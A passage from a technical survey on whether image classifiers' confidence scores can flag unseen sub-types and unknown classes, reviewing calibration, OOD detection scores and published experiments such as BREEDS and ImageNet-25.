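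A classifier that gave every beagle exactly 98% confidence and every borzoi exactly 97% would be calibrated on both breeds, yet a threshold of 97.5% would separate them perfectly. In any real classifier, confidence varies within a breed with the pose, light and background, and that variation is much larger than one percentage point.

The two readings agree when accuracy on the new breed is poor. If the classifier were right about only 60% of borzois, both would call for low confidence. They diverge as accuracy improves. The better a well-calibrated classifier generalizes to new breeds, the fewer of them an operator will find by looking for low confidence.

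Su and colleagues measure the two abilities separately. Their failure-detection AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one within the same group of pictures. Their novelty-detection AUROC is the chance that a picture of an unseen sub-type gets less confidence than a picture of a familiar one. The invented classifier has a failure-detection AUROC of 0.77 on borzois and a novelty-detection AUROC of 0.55. In their experiments with a ResNet-50, the novelty-detection AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.74 on three collections of photographs and 0.56 on a fourth, of plant and animal species.

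Some of that could have come from mistakes, which are more common on unseen sub-types and tend to have low confidence. Su and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only pictures that the network had classified correctly. The figures fell by at most 0.04, and they conclude that confidence does respond to novelty, though too weakly to act on. That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the invented classifier's novelty AUROC also stays at 0.55 when the wrong answers are left out, even though its confidence reflects only the chance of a mistake. This happens because new breeds contain more pictures that are hard to classify, including some that the classifier gets right.

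### Uncertainty about which label, and about whether any label applies

Li and colleagues reject the fourth step. They distinguish label uncertainty, which is doubt about which label on the list is correct, from OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution. Softmax confidence measures label uncertainty. Using it to detect unfamiliar inputs assumes that the two kinds of uncertainty rise and fall together, and they argue that no adjustment to the score can make that assumption hold.

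The threats to a classifier listed in Dietterich's slides show why one confidence score is not enough. The input may be close to the boundary between two labels, it may come from a region where the training labels were unreliable, there may have been little training data near it (as with a borzoi), or its class may have been missing from training (as with an aeroplane). Only the first two are directly matters of label uncertainty.

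If the two kinds of uncertainty are different, some familiar inputs should have high label uncertainty. Li and colleagues found such inputs in ImageNet, whose pictures often contain several objects but carry one official label. Human annotators had recorded which pictures fit more than one label, and networks were much less certain about these than about ordinary ImageNet pictures, although both came from the training distribution. ImageNet-OOD is a collection of pictures whose correct labels are not among those the networks were trained to use. The scores separated the multi-label pictures from the ImageNet-OOD pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

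Some unfamiliar inputs should also have low label uncertainty. Photographs of striped surfaces are an example. Networks trained on ImageNet were as certain about them as about familiar pictures, so using certainty to tell the two apart worked no better than chance. Across 14 networks and several sets of unfamiliar pictures, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

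Their language experiment is closer to the problem of sub-types. They trained a model on Multi-NLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on that collection. At the threshold that accepted 95% of Multi-NLI pairs, the model accepted more than 95% of the pairs from another collection, SNLI. Li and colleagues count this as a failure of detection. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model can label every pair correctly. Under the label rule it should accept them, just as a cat-or-dog classifier should accept a borzoi. Whether it was right to be confident depends on how accurate it was on SNLI.

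#### Features and feature distance

An alternative is to ignore the logits and measure how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance to the centre of the nearest class, scaled by how widely the features vary in each direction. Li and colleagues tested it on their network for aeroplanes, cats and trucks, in which the features of dogs overlap with those of cats. The network was 95% accurate on its three classes, but the distance separated dogs from those classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing.

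To estimate the best that any such measure could do, they trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. An operator couldn't do this in practice, because it requires having the unfamiliar pictures in advance. Even so, the classifier made errors on the harder collections. With features from DINOv2, a very large network trained on pictures from the internet, its error on ImageNet-OOD was above 5%. A network computes its logits from these features, so its confidence can't reflect information the features lack.

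When the features did contain the necessary information, the distance measure often gave it too little weight. Keeping only the directions that best separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. The right measure therefore depends on which unfamiliar inputs the classifier will receive.

The same difficulty affects methods that estimate how probable a picture is under the training distribution. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input $x$ is out-of-distribution rises with the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x \mid \text{training})$, and these methods estimate only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers drawn from two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, where familiar inputs are centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers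 scores −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although −2 is almost certainly familiar, and its AUROC is 0.86. A very inaccurate model that places the familiar numbers far below zero scores larger numbers as more suspicious and reaches 0.92, the best possible AUROC.

#### Uncertainty about the network itself

Another proposal is to measure epistemic uncertainty, meaning doubt that comes from having limited data, separately from aleatoric uncertainty, meaning doubt that more data could not remove. Instead of one setting $\theta$ of the network's internal numbers, the method considers many settings that fit the training data and splits the total uncertainty in two:

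$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is largest when the probabilities are evenly spread over the labels, and $I$ measures how much the answer depends on the setting. If half the settings give a 99% probability that the borzoi is a dog and the other half give 99% that it is a cat, the average is 50% for each label and nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic. If every setting gives 50% for each label, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. $I$ therefore looks like a direct measure of the missing evidence in step 3.

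Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited pictures of beagles and poodles, only one parameter setting would fit the data and epistemic uncertainty would vanish, even though the classifier could still encounter aeroplanes and borzois. They demonstrated this with a layer that sorted a trained network's features into aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they gave the layer more training pictures, it became worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures, until it did about as well as a layer with a single fixed setting.

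The demonstration is convincing for the layer it used, but that layer was linear, so any large set of pictures will determine its few parameters and therefore its answers for all inputs. In a model flexible enough that training on beagles did not constrain its answer for borzois, the epistemic uncertainty about borzois would remain however many beagles were in the training set. The objection is strongest against approximations that treat only the last layer as uncertain.

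#### Networks built to ignore the change

The part of the critique most relevant to a cat-or-dog classifier concerns covariate shift. Engineers design networks so that irrelevant changes to the input don't affect the output. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same small filters everywhere in a picture, which helps them recognize a dog in the left corner as well as in the right. Engineers train on cropped and altered copies of each picture for the same reason. Li and colleagues point out that using the resulting probabilities to signal covariate shift works against this design. A network that ignores breed when recognizing dogs, as intended, can't also lower its confidence whenever the breed is new.

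They recommend first deciding whether the classifier should generalize to unseen sub-types or detect them, and then developing methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The existing remedies they tried, including outlier exposure and an extra label for "anything else", did not remove the problem.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes its findings as complementary and traces one failure to a mistake in a widely used benchmark, whose builders had put a class from the training data among the supposedly unfamiliar inputs. Detection had an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing, which rose to 0.911 once the mistake was corrected. Li and colleagues used different benchmarks, so their figures stand, but a very low AUROC may sometimes reflect a faulty test.

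### Catching errors instead of novelty

An operator who only wants to avoid wrong answers can argue that label uncertainty is the right quantity to use, because they don't care whether a borzoi is new, only whether "dog" is correct. Most of the critique then no longer applies. Similar confidence on borzois and beagles is not a fault if the classifier is equally accurate on both, and the invariance that Li and colleagues describe becomes an advantage.

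The reply works only for inputs that have a correct label. Let $c$ be the chance that the classifier's answer is right if some label on the list is correct, and $u$ the chance that none is. Then

$$P(\text{answer is right}) = (1-u)\,c$$

Softmax confidence is at best an estimate of $c$. If a stream contains only pictures of cats and dogs, $u$ is zero and the operator needs only confidence, no matter how many of the breeds are new. If one picture in ten is an aeroplane or something else the classifier has no label for, a classifier with $c = 97\%$ is right only 87% of the time, and it could not have learned that factor of 0.9 from its training data. An operator who wants to catch errors therefore still has to detect the pictures that have no label, and the objection of Li and colleagues applies in full to those pictures.

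Even when $u$ is zero, the classifier's confidence still has to estimate $c$ well on the new breed. Training on beagles and poodles doesn't guarantee that, for the reason given in step 1. Su and colleagues found that confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on unseen sub-types, so a threshold that catches most mistakes on familiar breeds may miss many on borzois.

Pictures with several objects cause a smaller problem. If a photograph shows a desk and a laptop, and the network was trained on both classes, it may reasonably give each about 50%. A threshold above that would reject the photograph, even though either label would be correct and neither class is new to the network.

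The reply also assumes that the operator treats every rejected input alike. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examined classifiers trained on data with some wrong labels and found that their low-confidence mistakes on familiar classes got much the same scores as inputs from new classes. These made up 93.2% of all mistakes on familiar classes. If a person reviews everything the system rejects, mixing the two does little harm. But a biodiversity project may want to send possible new species to a taxonomist and blurry pictures of common ones to a volunteer, and a confidence threshold rejects both without distinguishing them.

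## What happens to accuracy and confidence on unseen sub-types

Researchers leave some sub-types out of training and compare the classifier's accuracy and confidence on familiar and unseen ones. In all the experiments described here, accuracy was lower on the unseen sub-types. Confidence usually fell less than half as much as accuracy did.

### Five network designs

In 2026, Su and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence on unseen sub-types for five network designs, from AlexNet (2012) to the more recent ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T. They trained every network from random weights, using only broad labels.

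The experiments used five image datasets. ImageNet-25 has 25 broad classes, such as "dog" and "fungus", with 383 familiar sub-types and 3,872 unseen ones. Each class in Living-17 and Nonliving-26 has two familiar and two unseen sub-types. In iNaturalist-25, the classes are biological orders and the sub-types are species, with 3,427 familiar and 3,427 unseen. CIFAR-100 has small images in 20 broad classes, each with three familiar and two unseen sub-types.

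The table gives the results for ResNet-50, except on CIFAR-100, where the smaller ResNet-18 took its place.

| Collection | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unseen | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| Living-17 | 89.2% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 84.4% |
| Nonliving-26 | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% |
| iNaturalist-25 | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
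| CIFAR-100 | 84.7% | 44.8% | 90.9% | 78.5% |

On ImageNet-25, the error rate rose from 9% on sub-types seen in training to 39% on unseen ones, but average confidence on the unseen ones was still 82%. Across all 22 combinations of network and dataset that Su and colleagues tested, accuracy fell by 7 to 40 percentage points and confidence by 2 to 16.

The usual summary of such a mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

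$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a classifier gives 800 answers with an average confidence of 95% and gets 93% of them right, and gives another 200 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 60% of them right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 2 and 10 points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 points. A perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of zero.

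For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, the ECE was 2.5 points on familiar sub-types and 21.7 on unseen ones. On Living-17, it rose from 4.5 to 27.6. ECE can depend on where the bins begin and end, so Su and colleagues recalculated it with bins that each held about the same number of answers. This changed the increase from familiar to unseen sub-types by at most 0.7 points.

An ECE computed on a mixture of sub-types can completely hide overconfidence on one of them. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident on every picture, and is right about 95% of beagles and 75% of borzois. If three quarters of the pictures show beagles and the rest show borzois, overall accuracy is 90% and the ECE is zero, even though the classifier is overconfident on borzois. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) make the general point in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* that calibration is usually evaluated as a function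 of confidence alone, which can hide kinds of input on which a model is systematically overconfident. To measure calibration on new breeds, an engineer has to calculate the ECE for them separately.

### Corrupted pictures with the same loss of accuracy

Confidence may fall less than accuracy on any difficult input. To test this, Su and colleagues corrupted test images of familiar sub-types in 15 ways, each at five strengths. For each type of corruption, they interpolated between the strengths to find where ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on unseen sub-types, then compared the two drops in confidence.

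| Collection | Fall in confidence from corruption | Fall in confidence from unseen sub-types |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-25 | 18.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Living-17 | 19.0 points | 8.9 points |
| Nonliving-26 | 23.1 points | 16.2 points |
| iNaturalist-25 | 8.3 points | 3.8 points |

Accuracy fell by about 28 points on both unseen sub-types and corrupted pictures, while confidence fell on average by 9.9 points on the unseen sub-types and 17.3 on the corrupted pictures. The network was therefore overconfident on both, but more so on the unseen sub-types.

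The comparison is weakest for iNaturalist-25. Even at the lowest strength, most corruptions reduced accuracy more than the unseen species did, so only three of the 15 could match that drop. Su and colleagues also ran the corruption test only on ResNet-50.

### Dogs and big cats

The averages combine broad classes with very different results. These are some of the 25 classes in ImageNet-25, again for ResNet-50:

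| Broad class | Familiar sub-types | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unseen | ECE, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% | 96.0% | 2.2 points |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7% | 91.3% | 3.5 points |
| Fish | 11 | 94.3% | 81.3% | 7.0 points |
| Vegetable | 11 | 93.3% | 49.7% | 27.5 points |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3% | 19.3% | 60.0 points |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% | 5.3% | 80.6 points |

The network recognized new kinds of dog almost as well as familiar ones, and its confidence on them was close to its accuracy. It classified only about 5% of pictures of unseen big cats correctly, but was still highly confident. Some of those errors may be because "cat" is a separate label.

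The more familiar sub-types a class had, the less overconfident the classifier tended to be on its unseen ones. The rank correlation was −0.82, where −1 would mean that every class with more familiar sub-types had less overconfidence. But the number of familiar sub-types isn't enough to predict the result for a particular class. Fish and vegetables each had 11, yet the ECE was about four times as large for unseen vegetables as for unseen fish.

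Classes with more sub-types usually have more training pictures too, and the extra pictures might explain the better results. Su and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that varied the number of sub-types per class but kept the number of training pictures fixed. Going from one sub-type to four raised accuracy on unseen sub-types from 26.1% to 45.8% and lowered the ECE from 32.5 to 25.8 points. More varied sub-types therefore do help, although with four the network was still wrong more than half the time. The experiment stopped at four, so we can't tell from it how much of the dog result comes from having 117 sub-types.

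Given these results, the cat-or-dog classifier trained on forty breeds is a relatively favourable case. A classifier trained on only two species of bear should do much worse on unseen species, even if it is about as accurate on those two as the cat-or-dog classifier is on its training breeds.

### Earlier tests of accuracy

Before 2026, most researchers who held out sub-types measured only whether the broad label was right. When Hendrycks and Dietterich did this with their icons in 2018, three networks gave the right broad label for 57.5% to 60.0% of the held-out sub-types. A shortage of training data is unlikely to explain these errors, because the same three designs were at least 97% accurate when the held-out icons were just other versions of familiar ones, such as a redrawn football from a different release of Android.

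The same weakness appeared with photographs. CIFAR-100 has five sub-types in each of its 20 broad classes, and the network was trained with one, two, three or four of the five held out. On average across these four settings, it gave the wrong broad class for 59.7% of pictures of held-out sub-types and 13.2% of pictures of familiar ones. The average includes the severe case in which the network had seen only one sub-type of each class.

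To test with more data, Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 25 broad classes from ImageNet-22K, a very large set of labelled photographs. They counted a sub-type as familiar if it also belonged to ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class subset that most image classifiers of the time were trained on, and as unseen if it appeared only in the larger set. They could therefore start from existing classifiers and train them further on the familiar sub-types to name the 25 broad classes. The networks again did noticeably worse on unseen sub-types, even though they had been trained on millions of pictures. Su and colleagues reused this division of sub-types in ImageNet-25, and their ResNet-50 lost 30 points of accuracy on it.

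#### BREEDS

A broad class can be hard to extend to new sub-types because its members have little in common. WordNet, the word hierarchy that organizes ImageNet's labels, groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings". A network whose only training examples of coverings were umbrellas would have little basis for recognizing a roof as a covering.

Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) tried to remove this problem in *BREEDS* by rearranging the hierarchy by hand so that each group shared visual characteristics and groups at the same level were about equally specific. They then chose broad classes from the new hierarchy and randomly split the ImageNet classes within each one between training and testing. For example, a network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to label Dalmatians. Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are two of the resulting tasks.

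All the pictures come from ImageNet, so people collected the photographs of familiar and unseen sub-types in much the same way. The random division also makes it unlikely that one group is harder than the other. Without these precautions, a fall in accuracy might reflect a different kind of photograph or a harder set of test animals.

Networks did much worse on the unseen sub-types, although those that were more accurate on familiar sub-types tended to be more accurate on unseen ones too. On Living-17, the accuracy of Su and colleagues' ResNet-50 fell from 89% to 57%. Santurkar and colleagues also gave the tasks to people, and the change of sub-types did not significantly affect their performance, so ambiguous new pictures or broad labels that make no visual sense cannot explain the networks' drop.

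Santurkar and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of each network on pictures of the previously unseen sub-types. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, so part of the original drop came from how the last layer had combined the features from the earlier layers. The remaining errors suggest that the features themselves were less useful for the new sub-types.

They also tried training methods that make networks more resistant to corrupted images. Many of these methods slightly improved accuracy on unseen sub-types, sometimes while lowering it on familiar ones. The gains were much smaller than the same methods produce on corrupted images. Corruption and new sub-types therefore seem to need different remedies, which is consistent with the difference in confidence that Su and colleagues later found.

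### New breeds, species and ages

Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem measured confidence on unseen sub-types in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2020). One task was to tell cats from dogs. They trained a network on 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds, then tested it on 5 other dog breeds and 3 other cat breeds. Another task was to label animals as mammals, birds, fish or "herptiles" (reptiles and amphibians). They trained on half of the ImageNet classes in each group and tested on the other half. A third task was to label faces as male or female. They trained on faces of people aged 18 to 59 and used younger and older people as the unfamiliar examples.

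The network, a ResNet-18, was first trained to recognize scenes, such as kitchens and beaches, and then trained separately on each task. The training was repeated ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

Li and Hoiem were particularly concerned about mistakes made with very high confidence, and invented a measure for them called E99. It is the error rate among answers given with at least 99% confidence:

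$$\text{E99} = \frac{\text{wrong answers with confidence} \ge 99\%}{\text{all answers with confidence} \ge 99\%}$$

E99 is the error rate among the answers a system would accept at a confidence threshold of 99%, so it should be below 1% if the classifier is well calibrated. ECE in this table is on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.078 means 7.8 percentage points.

| Task | Error, familiar | Error, unseen | ECE, familiar | ECE, unseen | E99, familiar | E99, unseen |
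|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 1.6% | 9.5% | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.39% | 5.25% |
| Kind of animal | 10.4% | 29.1% | 0.048 | 0.187 | 1.34% | 8.70% |
| Male or female face | 2.8% | 14.7% | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.47% | 6.02% |

When the classifier answered "cat" or "dog" with at least 99% confidence, it was wrong about one time in 250 on familiar breeds and about one time in 19 on unseen breeds. An operator who chose the 99% threshold because it worked well on familiar breeds would get about 13 times the expected error rate on unseen breeds.

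In Li and Hoiem's fourth task, the object classes stayed the same but the pictures came from a different collection. Both collections used photographs from Flickr. E99 rose only from 0.22% to 0.55%, and the network remained well calibrated. This is only a rough comparison with the other tasks because one picture could contain several objects, but it suggests that a new set of similar photographs is much less of a problem than new breeds or ages.

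Their tables don't give average confidence, but we can estimate it by assuming that the classifier is overconfident in every bin, which makes the ECE equal to average confidence minus accuracy. By this estimate, average confidence in the cat-or-dog task fell from about 99.4% to 98.3%, while accuracy fell from 98.4% to 90.5%. The drop in confidence was roughly 15% of the drop in accuracy. The same calculation gives 26% for the kinds of animal and 20% for the faces.

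For the networks that Su and colleagues trained from random weights, the figure was between 21% and 44%. The two studies' results on this measure are close, even though they used different pictures, numbers of labels and training methods. Their losses of accuracy differed far more, ranging from under 3 points for dogs in ImageNet-25 to 91 points for big cats. The loss on the cat-or-dog task was 8 points.

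### A threshold chosen on familiar sub-types

Su and colleagues set the confidence threshold for ResNet-50 so that it rejected 5% of pictures of familiar sub-types. The same threshold rejected only 12% to 16% of pictures of unseen sub-types on ImageNet-25, Living-17 and Nonliving-26, and only 6% on iNaturalist-25.

If the operator wanted a person to review unseen sub-types, this threshold has failed, because the system accepts at least 84% of them. If the operator was willing to accept correct answers on new sub-types, the result depends on the error rate among accepted answers, and the published figures are enough to calculate a minimum. On ImageNet-25, 39.3% of answers on unseen sub-types were wrong. Even if every rejected picture were one of those mistakes, out of every 100 pictures at least 23.3 mistakes would remain among 84 accepted answers, an error rate of 28%. For familiar sub-types,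 the error rate among accepted answers is at most 9.5%.

In practice the rate would be higher than 28%, because a threshold also rejects some correct answers. Failure-detection AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from mistakes. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25, it was 0.93 on familiar sub-types and 0.78 on unseen ones. On Living-17 it fell from 0.93 to 0.75, and on iNaturalist-25 only from 0.90 to 0.85. Confidence was therefore still somewhat useful for deciding which answers to trust on unseen sub-types in all three datasets.

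To cover thresholds other than the 5% one, Su and colleagues calculated the error rate among accepted answers as the system accepts more of them, starting with the most confident. Averaged over the whole range, the error rate was 1.1% for familiar sub-types in ImageNet-25 and 19.6% for unseen ones. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because the network made four times as many mistakes on unseen sub-types before any answers were rejected. The extra mistakes don't explain the lower AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common mistakes are.

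Calibrating a classifier's confidence on familiar sub-types doesn't make it reliable on unseen ones. Su and colleagues tried temperature scaling on ImageNet-25, which reduced the ECE to 1.4 points on familiar sub-types but left it at 17.8 on unseen ones. Li and Hoiem also found that calibrating on familiar data reduced the error on unfamiliar data but left confidence too high. Combining several calibrated networks reduced the error further.

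A threshold may still be useful for some broad classes. In ImageNet-25, a system that accepted all of the network's answers on unseen sub-types would be wrong 4% of the time for dogs and 95% of the time for big cats. An operator can't tell from a single threshold for all 25 classes which of these situations applies.

### Larger and pretrained networks

Making the network larger has done little to close the gap. On ImageNet-25, the ECE rose from familiar to unseen sub-types by 18.6 points for ResNet-18, 19.2 for the deeper ResNet-50, and 19.3 for AlexNet. ViT-B/16 had the largest rise of the five designs, at 25.4 points. Su and colleagues trained it from random weights on fewer than half a million pictures, so its result is weak evidence about the large vision transformers now in use. Li and Hoiem repeated their face task with the much deeper DenseNet-161 and got nearly the same E99 on unfamiliar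 ages, 6.6% compared with 6.0% for ResNet-18.

Pretraining helped more. Su and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had already learned ImageNet's 1,000 detailed classes, kept its features fixed, and trained a new last layer to name the 25 broad classes. They compared it with the network trained from random weights:

| Change from familiar to unseen sub-types | Random weights | Pretrained on ImageNet |
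|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 30.3 points | 28.0 points |
| Fall in confidence | 11.2 points | 14.5 points |
| Rise in ECE | 19.2 points | 12.8 points |

The pretrained network lost almost as much accuracy as the network trained from random weights, but its confidence fell further, which removed about a third of the excess calibration error. Its features also separated unseen sub-types from familiar ones much better, with the Mahalanobis distance detecting unseen sub-types at an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.45 for the network trained from random weights. This is likely because pretraining on 1,000 detailed classes requires features that distinguish breeds.

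Generative classifiers may lose less accuracy on unseen sub-types. A generative classifier learns what pictures of each class look like and chooses the class that best accounts for the new picture, whereas an ordinary network only learns to tell the classes apart. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports tests on Living-17 and on Entity-30, another BREEDS task. Generative classifiers were more accurate on unseen sub-types than ordinary networks with the same accuracy on familiar ones, and the effect was much stronger on Entity-30. The tests didn't cover confidence, so they don't show how a generative classifier would behave with a threshold.

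There is less evidence about models trained on pictures and text from the web. Su and colleagues list foundation models (large general-purpose networks) and vision-language models among the cases still to be tested. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (2024) used Entity-30 to compare ways of adapting CLIP, but the comparison was based on accuracy rather than confidence.

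In a related study, *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2026) instructed vision-language models to withhold an answer when they were uncertain. On natural images such as those in ImageNet, this made the models much more reliable, and almost perfectly reliable in several settings. It did not work for classifying the shapes of galaxies, where the models lacked the specialized knowledge to judge their own uncertainty. Models may have the same problem with a catalogue of rare insects.

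Testing these models on unseen sub-types is also harder than testing a network trained from random weights. Their web training data probably included thousands of photos of borzois, so removing borzois from the last stage of training doesn't make them an unseen sub-type. A fair test would need sub-types that were also absent from the web data, such as species that nobody had photographed until after the model was trained.

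## Choosing and training a confidence score

The highest softmax probability is only one of the scores to which a threshold can be applied. An engineer can also compute other scores from the same network, correct the softmax probability afterwards, or train the network to be less confident on selected pictures. Each option affects both the borzoi and the aeroplane, and often improves the result for one while making the other worse.

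### Four scores from one network

As before, $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of picture $x$, $\mu_c$ the average features of the training pictures in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how widely the features vary around those averages. The four most common scores are:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Softmax probability | $\max_k \, e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ |
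| Maximum logit | $\max_k \, z_k$ |
| Negative energy | $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ |
| Negative Mahalanobis distance (squared) | $-\min_c \, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$ |

A higher value favours acceptance in every row. (Papers usually define energy with the opposite sign, so that high energy marks a suspicious input.) A simple identity links the first three scores:

$$\log(\text{softmax probability}) = \text{maximum logit} - \text{negative energy}$$

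The maximum logit and the energy both reflect how high the logits are overall. The subtraction in softmax cancels that level, so softmax could not separate the aeroplane from the beagle in the earlier example. The example below repeats those two pictures and adds two invented borzois, with logits for "cat", "dog" and "rabbit" in that order.

| Picture | Logits | Softmax probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
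|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 2, 5, 1 | 93.6% | 5.0 | 5.07 |
| Borzoi, weak match to every label | 0.5, 3.5, −0.5 | 93.6% | 3.5 | 3.57 |
| Borzoi, looks partly like a cat | 4, 5, 1 | 72.1% | 5.0 | 5.33 |
| Aeroplane | −2, 1, −3 | 93.6% | 1.0 | 1.07 |

The weakly matching borzoi has the same gaps between its logits as the beagle, so its softmax probability is the same, but its maximum logit and negative energy are lower. The cat-like borzoi has strong logits for both "dog" and "cat". Compared with the beagle, it has a lower softmax probability, the same maximum logit, and a higher negative energy, because negative energy increases with every label's logit. A softmax threshold of 80% would reject only the cat-like borzoi, and a maximum-logit threshold of 4 would reject the weakly matching borzoi and the aeroplane.

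Energy and the maximum logit usually give similar results. With $K$ labels, the sum in the energy formula is between $e^{\max z}$ and $K e^{\max z}$, so negative energy exceeds the maximum logit by between 0 and $\log K$. The gap is at most 0.69 for a cat-or-dog classifier, but can reach 6.9 with 1,000 labels.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features directly. Suppose a network has only two features, which vary independently with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the average dog is at (6, 2). The squared distance from that average is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the variance of its feature:

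| Picture | Features | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle | (5, 2.2) | 1/4 + 0.04/0.25 = 0.41 |
| Borzoi | (9, 2.5) | 9/4 + 0.25/0.25 = 3.25 |
| Aeroplane | (6, 4) | 0/4 + 4/0.25 = 16 |

In Euclidean distance, the aeroplane is 2 units from the average dog and the borzoi is about 3. The aeroplane has the larger Mahalanobis distance because it differs in a feature that hardly varies among familiar pictures. The borzoi's score depends on whether the network has features that separate breeds, which is more likely after pretraining on detailed classes.

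### Catching mistakes and catching unknown classes

Averly and Chao compared five scores on networks that classify ImageNet pictures: softmax probability, maximum logit, energy, GradNorm (which uses gradients) and ViM (which combines logits and features). For each score, they chose the threshold that accepted 95% of the correctly classified ImageNet pictures, then checked which other pictures it accepted.

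Softmax probability accepted the fewest misclassified ImageNet pictures with every network tested. It was also generally best at separating right answers from wrong ones on covariate-shifted pictures, such as sketches. This makes sense because training raises the softmax probability of the correct label but does not directly constrain the overall level of the logits. The hard part was accepting correctly classified shifted pictures while rejecting misclassified ordinary ones, and the other scores mixed those two groups together.

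No score was consistently best across eight collections of unknown classes. Softmax tended to do worse than the other scores on the more accurate networks, but it was the best score for the CLIP version of ResNet50. A more accurate classifier usually made every kind of detection easier. The exceptions were GradNorm, which got worse as networks improved, and a ResNet50 trained with a newer recipe, which was more accurate than many of the other networks but worse at detection. Averly and Chao suspect that some tricks in that recipe make networks more overconfident.

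Using softmax to reject every restyled picture in ImageNet-R got harder as the classifier got better. The standard ResNet50 labelled 36.2% of ImageNet-R correctly, and the largest CLIP network labelled 87.7% correctly. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, ResNet50 accepted 71.6% of ImageNet-R and the CLIP network accepted 96.1%.

The results in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) are broadly consistent with this, though the advantage of softmax is small and has exceptions. The paper reports the accuracy of accepted answers, averaged as the share accepted increases. Softmax scored 99.3% and the maximum logit 98.9% on CIFAR-10, and 74.5% and 73.3% on satellite images from later years than the training data. On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, the maximum logit did better, at 71.7% to 70.1%. In tests with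 unknown classes, the gap between scores depended on how different those classes were from the training classes. A CIFAR-100 classifier detected pictures from other collections with an AUROC of 0.70 using softmax, 0.78 using the maximum logit and 0.92 using Mahalanobis distance. When the unknown classes were the other half of CIFAR-100, softmax and the maximum logit were almost level, at 0.75 and 0.76.

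#### Newer tests

Most comparisons of scores use clean pictures. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, applied the same severe corruption to familiar and unknown pictures alike, as fog would affect everything a camera sees. These are average AUROCs for detecting unknown classes with an ImageNet classifier:

| Score | Clean pictures | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
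| Softmax probability | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Maximum logit | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Energy | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance (one layer) | 0.81 | 0.26 |

An AUROC of 0.26 is far worse than guessing: a corrupted picture of a familiar class was usually scored as less familiar than a corrupted picture of an unknown one. The Mahalanobis distance compares each picture with averages from clean training data, and the corruption moved all the pictures away from those averages. An operator who uses feature distance to find new breeds may therefore mostly flag pictures taken in bad weather.

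The same paper proposes DART, which replaces the training averages with two running averages computed from incoming pictures, one for those that seem familiar and one for those that seem unknown. It scores each new picture by which average is closer. Its AUROC was 0.96 on clean pictures and 0.89 on corrupted ones. DART relies on the unknown pictures having something in common, and its AUROC fell to 0.68 when they came from five different collections at once. Nothing in the method determines whether a borzoi should count as familiar or unknown, and the experiments used corruptions and unknown classes rather than new sub-types.

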